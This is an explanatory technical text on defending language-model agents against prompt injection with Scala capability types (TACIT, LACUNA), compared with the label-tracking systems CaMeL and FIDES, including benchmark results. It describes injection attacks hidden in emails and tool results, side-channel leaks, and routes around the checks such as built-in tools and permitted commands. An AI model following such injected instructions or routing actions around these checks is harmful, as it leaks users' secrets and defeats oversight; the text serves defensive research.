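The differential privacy guarantee also does not require the network to perform well. A program that ignores its data and always returns a network with every weight at zero has a privacy loss of 0. A privately trained network can still misread a scan or fail when an attacker changes a few pixels. A developer who needs protection against these failures has to specify and verify it separately.

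## Language-model agents: capability types in TACIT and LACUNA

Types can restrict what a language model's output does without specifying the model itself, much as privacy types don't specify the trained network. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending email. If the model has to write those actions as code, a type checker can reject code with disallowed effects before any of it runs.

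The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward a private message to an outsider. Training and text filters make a model less likely to follow such instructions, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

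Martin Odersky and four colleagues at EPFL built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) in 2026. A TACIT agent acts by submitting Scala programs, which run only if they pass the type checker. The same five and another colleague then built LACUNA, which places requests to the language model inside a typed program.

### Capabilities and capture sets

A capability is a program value that grants permission to perform an effect. A file handle, for example, lets code read or write a file, and code without a handle cannot touch the file. Most capability systems enforce this only while the program runs. Scala 3 has an experimental feature, capture checking, that also records capabilities in types. The capture set of a value lists the capabilities it may use:

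```
s => s.length         : String -> Int
s => log.write(s)     : String ->{log} Unit
```

Here `log` is the capability to write to a log file, and `Unit` is the result type of a function that returns nothing useful. The function that measures a text's length is pure, meaning its capture set is empty. The function that writes to the log has `log` in its capture set, and so does any function that calls it. The checker accepts a pure function wherever the program allows one that uses `log`, but rejects a function that uses `log` where the program requires a pure one.

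Types also control how long a permission lasts. In TACIT, `requestFileSystem("/project") { ... }` gives the code in braces a capability for the files under `/project`. The block's result type must not refer to this capability, so a program can return the text of a file, but not a file handle or a function that would read a file later. Network access and external commands work the same way, with a list of permitted hosts or commands.

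*Safe Scala*, an introduction by the software consultancy VirtusLab, points out that trusted libraries can leave some checks until run time. TACIT does this for directories, with a library that checks each path when the program uses it and raises an error if the path is outside `/project`.

### The Classified wrapper

TACIT's main example is a coding agent whose language model runs on another company's servers. The project directory contains API keys and confidential documents. The agent should be able to work with this material without revealing it to the hosted model.

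TACIT therefore returns the contents of protected files as a `Classified[String]` instead of an ordinary `String`. The essential part of the wrapper is:

```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The method `map` applies a function to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The plain arrow in its type means the function must be pure. If a program prints a `Classified` value, the hosted model receives only a row of asterisks, while the user's terminal shows the real content.

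The following program, adapted from lampepfl's *TACIT*, the README on the EPFL group's GitHub page, passes the check:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val contract = readClassified("secrets/contract.txt")
  val summary  = chat("Summarise this contract:", contract)
  writeClassified("secrets/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

The function `chat` sends the contract to a separate model that the user trusts, normally one on the user's own machine, and returns the summary as a `Classified[String]`. The function `writeClassified` can save the summary only in a protected location. The hosted model writes this program without receiving the contract or the summary.

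The next program tries to print an API key, and the compiler rejects it:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("secrets/api-key.txt")
  key.map(s => println(s))
}
```

1. Printing requires a capability for output, which the checker tracks under a name such as `io`.
2. The function passed to `map` therefore has the type `String ->{io} Unit`.
3. `map` requires a function with an empty capture set.
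4. The types don't match, so none of the program runs. The model receives the compiler's error message and can try again.

The same rule rejects a function that writes the key to an ordinary file or sends it over the network. It also stops leaks that copy no part of the secret. For example, `map` rejects a function that prints "yes" if the key begins with A, because the output would reveal something about the key. If the function returns "yes" instead, the answer stays inside the wrapper.

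A sandbox, which limits the files and hosts a process can reach, would not catch these leaks, because the agent must be able to read project files and communicate with its hosted model. The leaks come from passing data from one permitted operation to another.

### The three properties TACIT requires

TACIT's guarantee depends on three properties of the language in which the agent writes.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
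| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability safety | Code cannot forge a capability or hide that it uses one | A type cast relabels a printing function as pure |
| Capability completeness | Every effect that matters for safety requires a capability | A library function opens a network connection without one |
| Local purity | The checker can require a particular piece of code to have no side effects | The language tracks capabilities only at run time, so `map` cannot demand a pure function |

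Ordinary Scala allows unchecked casts and direct access to files, so it lacks the first two properties. TACIT is designed to compile the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids casts, reflection (finding parts of a program by name while it runs) and any library not declared safe.

The TACIT README (lampepfl) described safe mode as still under development. In the meantime, TACIT searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns, with plans to adopt the official mode soon. This search is weaker than safe mode because it blocks only the patterns someone has listed. For example, a developer who adds a controlled way to query a database also has to add patterns that block direct access to it.

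Machine-checked proofs show that the basic type system for capture checking is sound. The EPFL team has not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides capability safety and local purity.

### Threat model and trusted parts

TACIT treats the hosted model as an adversary. The guarantee should hold whether the model makes a mistake, follows a hidden instruction or tries to steal a secret.

The trusted base includes the Scala compiler and the program that runs the agent's code. It also includes a library of about 1,000 lines through which that code accesses files, commands and the network. Library authors can mark code with `@assumeSafe`. As with `assume` in Liquid Haskell, the compiler then treats the code as safe without checking it. VirtusLab explains that the agent's own code cannot contain this annotation, since a model could otherwise use it to bypass the restrictions.

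The user's settings are part of the trusted base too. `chat` needs no capability, because TACIT assumes that the model behind it is trustworthy. But users can connect `chat` to any service with a compatible interface. If a user entered the address of a cloud provider, the accepted program above would still pass the type check and would send the contract to that provider. TACIT also protects only the directories that the user lists, so an API key pasted into a source file outside them reaches the hosted model as plain text.

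### What the TACIT tests found

The EPFL team tested TACIT with two hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, on a small software project with a directory of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials per model. In another 11 trials, the user's own request was malicious. Five of these requests asked directly for secrets, and six used a pretext such as an emergency password change. The team ran every trial with secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and again with secrets as plain strings.

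| Model | Trials | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 0 | 0 |
| | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 0 | 3 |
| | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

Both models completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper than without it. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2%, and MiniMax's from 88.3% to 90.0%. The EPFL team suggests that Sonnet did worse without the wrapper because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

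Sonnet resisted all 120 injections even without the types, so those trials show little about what the types add for that model. The number of trials is also small. If one trial in fifty leaked a secret, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no leak in 131 trials. The case for TACIT therefore rests mainly on the type rule, and the trials are a useful check that the software applies it.

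The team also measured whether writing typed programs makes agents less capable. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, agents normally call tools by filling in a structured form. When three models wrote Scala programs instead, they solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more of the airline and retail tasks. The compiler rejected few programs, and no more than 8% needed a retry for any model and domain. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. lampepfl summarises both benchmarks as matching or slightly exceeding ordinary tool calls, which is not quite right for SWE-bench Lite, where the score with TACIT was 1.6 percentage points lower.

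The customer-service functions return data such as a flight reservation, and none of it is `Classified`. The τ²-bench results therefore show that these models can write typed Scala, but they don't measure how well the models perform when much of the data is hidden from them.

### LACUNA: a request with a fixed result type

In TACIT, the agent sends complete programs to a separate tool. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, instead make the request to the model an expression in a program:

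```
agent[T](task) : T
```

Here `task` is an instruction in ordinary language and `T` is the type that the result must have. Programming tools call such a gap a typed hole. When the program reaches it, LACUNA fills it as follows:

1. It sends the model the instruction, the type `T`, the surrounding source code and a list of the variables available at that point.
2. The model returns Scala code.
3. LACUNA inserts the code into the gap and runs the ordinary Scala compiler on the result.
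4. If the code passes, it runs and produces a value of type `T`. If it fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a set limit.

Suppose a program has a variable `balance` with the value 100, and asks for a whole number:

```
agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")

-- code from the model:
balance = balance - 50
"remaining: " + balance      -- rejected: text, not a whole number
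```

LACUNA rejects the code as a whole, so `balance` is still 100 when the model tries again. A system that ran the code and checked only the result would already have subtracted 50. A second attempt would then reduce the balance to 0.

This protection applies to each piece of generated code separately. The code may contain further `agent` requests, which LACUNA fills only when the program reaches them. If the code subtracts 50 and then makes a request that the model never fills correctly, the subtraction has already happened. The same is true if a network connection fails halfway through.

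When capture checking is on, the variables around the gap also determine the agent's permissions. If only a file-reading capability is available there, code in the gap can read files but cannot send them anywhere, even if the model follows a hidden instruction to do so.

Zhao and colleagues use this to make TACIT's wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the hosted model must write the function for `map` before any model has read the document. With LACUNA, that function can contain a request to a trusted local model, which reads the document and writes code for it. LACUNA compiles this code inside the same pure function, so it cannot have side effects either.

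### How LACUNA performed

Zhao and colleagues first tested the checker without a language model, on about 400 combinations of surrounding and inserted code. Some were correct, and others contained mistakes that agents often make. The checker gave the expected result in every case.

Zhao and colleagues then tested LACUNA on the 830 research questions of BrowseComp-Plus, which an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With the model deepseek-v4-flash, LACUNA answered 27.1% correctly. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated programs, and two-thirds of the questions needed no retry. Zhao and colleagues say that the type checks did not reduce accuracy, but they did not run the same model on this benchmark without the checks.

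On τ²-bench they did make such a comparison, with one attempt at each of 392 tasks.

| Model | Ordinary tool calls | LACUNA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the result for deepseek-v4-flash as "on par", although LACUNA solved about 55 fewer tasks. The largest drop was in retail, where the success rate fell from 80.9% to 58.8% and the compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs. A rejected program cannot do harm, but an agent makes no progress if the compiler keeps rejecting its programs. With the weaker gemini model, the compiler rejected 89% of the programs in the telecom domain.

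These losses contrast with TACIT's small gains on the same benchmark. The two studies used different models and organised the conversation differently, so the comparison does not show which part of LACUNA's design caused the losses.

### Labels that follow the data: CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) and FIDES (Microsoft, 2025) address prompt injection by tracking information while the agent runs. They label data and check the labels before the agent uses a tool. The labels usually record whether data is public or secret (confidentiality) and whether it is trusted or untrusted (integrity), as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes.

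When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label for each. FIDES also keeps a label for everything its planner, the model that chooses the actions, has seen so far. The label might change like this:

| Information added to the conversation | Confidentiality | Integrity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | Public | Trusted |
| A result from a company database | Secret | Trusted |
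| A result from the public web | Secret | Untrusted |

According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES compares each tool call with this combined label and with the labels of the call's arguments. A policy could forbid the agent from sending email outside the company after the web search. A hidden instruction might still cause the model to request such an email, but FIDES would not send it.

The drawback is that one untrusted sentence can block most useful actions for the rest of the task. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem with the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planner works with variable names and does not see the untrusted text stored in the variables. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text when necessary.

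In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data, whereas a TACIT capability grants permission. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that Python's dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to analyse a plan before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about information flow.

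FIDES hides a result from the planner only if reading it would restrict later actions. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that need the hidden content from those that don't. An agent can send a document to a manager without reading it, but to complete "the tasks due today" on a list, it has to find out what they are. When a task needs the content, FIDES queries the second model for an answer in a fixed format. An answer that can only be "yes" or "no" cannot contain a hidden instruction, so a policy can restrict it less than free text. The label records the answer's type so that policies can make this distinction.

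### Guarantees before and during the run

| | TACIT and LACUNA | CaMeL | FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracks | Capabilities that code may use | Labels on values | Labels on values and on the planner's conversation |
| Time of the check | Before each generated program runs | During the run, before tool calls | During the run, before tool calls |
| Form of the agent's actions | Scala programs | Plans in a subset of Python | Ordinary tool calls |
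| Work for developers | A typed library for each set of tools | Policies and a custom interpreter | Policies and labels for data sources |

FIDES enforces what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that passes directly from one place to another but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choices. If an agent sends "yes" when a salary is above 50,000 and "no" otherwise, the message reveals information about the salary without containing any part of it. Costa and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. TACIT's `map` forbids both messages because sending a message is a side effect.

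Labels can express finer policies than TACIT's wrapper can. In FIDES, a label can be the set of people allowed to read a document. If Alice and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both. TACIT's wrapper has a single level and does not record who may read the content, but the EPFL team suggests adding checks of this kind to its library later.

The EPFL team also argues that label tracking fails once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, because the text no longer has a label. This is a problem for systems that label only individual values. FIDES avoids it by labelling the whole conversation, but blocks more actions as a result.

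*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues for run-time checks because an agent's code does not exist until the model writes it, so nobody can analyse it in advance. It proves a noninterference theorem for its own agent language, which means roughly that changes in protected data cannot affect what an observer without permission sees. TACIT and LACUNA address the same problem by rerunning the compiler whenever the model produces new code.

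### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, a common test for these defences, gives agents tasks in banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel, and hides instructions in the tool results to divert them. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were enforced. Without enforcement, its extra machinery reduced the share of completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. When policies were enforced on both, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, because more of its planner's conversation remained trusted.

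Zhao and colleagues compare the other three systems on two models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and its last row gives the total number of successful attacks across both models.

| Model and domain | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemini-2.5-pro: banking | 52.8 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| gemini-2.5-pro: office work | 53.8 | 50.5 | 56.3 |
| gemini-2.5-pro: Slack | 48.6 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
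| gemini-2.5-pro: travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| o4-mini-high: banking | 62.5 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| o4-mini-high: office work | 81.4 | 52.9 | 55.5 |
| o4-mini-high: Slack | 68.6 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| o4-mini-high: travel | 74.3 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Successful attacks in 1,898 trials | 1 | 1 | 8 |

No system completes the most tasks in every setting. With one model, CaMeL completed almost no travel tasks, but with the other it completed far more office and Slack tasks than the other systems. The figures for CaMeL and TACIT come from earlier studies. The table has no column for an unprotected agent, so it does not show how much each defence reduces task completion.

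The one successful attack on TACIT is a borderline case. The attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted, but also showed the user the reviews. AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

The AgentDojo version of TACIT also seems to enforce a weaker rule than the file example. Some tasks require an agent to act on text that it must not see, such as paying a bill stored in a file. A strictly pure `map` could not make the payment. However, the payment function's published signature requires no capability, and the agent's instructions include a warning that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. This suggests that the AgentDojo version allows payments and emails inside `map`. If so, the protection comes mainly from having the agent write its program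 before hostile text can influence it, and a forged bill could still supply the wrong account number.

### Wrong actions that pass the type check

None of these type rules prevents hostile text from misleading a model. In LACUNA, text from a web page can become part of the next request to the model and affect the code it writes. The compiler then limits that code to the available capabilities. An attack can still succeed if it causes the model to misuse a capability that the task needs, and Zhao and colleagues consider the attacks that succeeded consistent with this limitation.

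Honest mistakes can pass the type checker in the same way. VirtusLab mentions an agent that is asked to tidy a photo collection and deletes all the photos. TACIT's standard file capability includes deletion, so a program that did this inside the permitted directory would type-check. A library author could prevent this by providing a capability that reads and moves files but cannot delete them. As with the conditions in a library contract, someone has to foresee the danger first.

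Zhao and colleagues propose adding refinement types to LACUNA's gaps. For the bank balance, such a type could require the new balance to equal the old one minus 50. This works only where somebody can write the condition down. For example, a type can require a contract review to be text, but it can't require the review to be fair.

### Effects outside the typed library

The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the typed library. Many coding agents have built-in tools for reading files, running commands and opening web pages, and TACIT does not check these. lampepfl advises users to disable them, because an agent whose Scala program fails the check could otherwise perform the same action with a built-in tool.

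External commands are a similar exception. TACIT can restrict an agent to a list of commands, but once a command starts, Scala's types no longer apply to it. The EPFL team gives the build tool sbt as an example of a command users might permit, but sbt runs code from the project, which the agent may have just changed. The team recommends combining TACIT with a sandbox where security is critical.

The types also do not prevent leaks through running time. A pure function may take longer for some secrets than for others, and an observer who can measure the delay learns something about the secret. The types do not ensure that a program finishes either, so LACUNA relies on limits on time and on the depth of nested requests.

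Stricter permissions also make an agent less useful. An agent that may not read email cannot follow instructions hidden in one, but it cannot notice that a meeting has moved and adjust its plan either. For this reason, VirtusLab warns against classifying too much data. The developer has to decide which data to hide and which capabilities each task needs.
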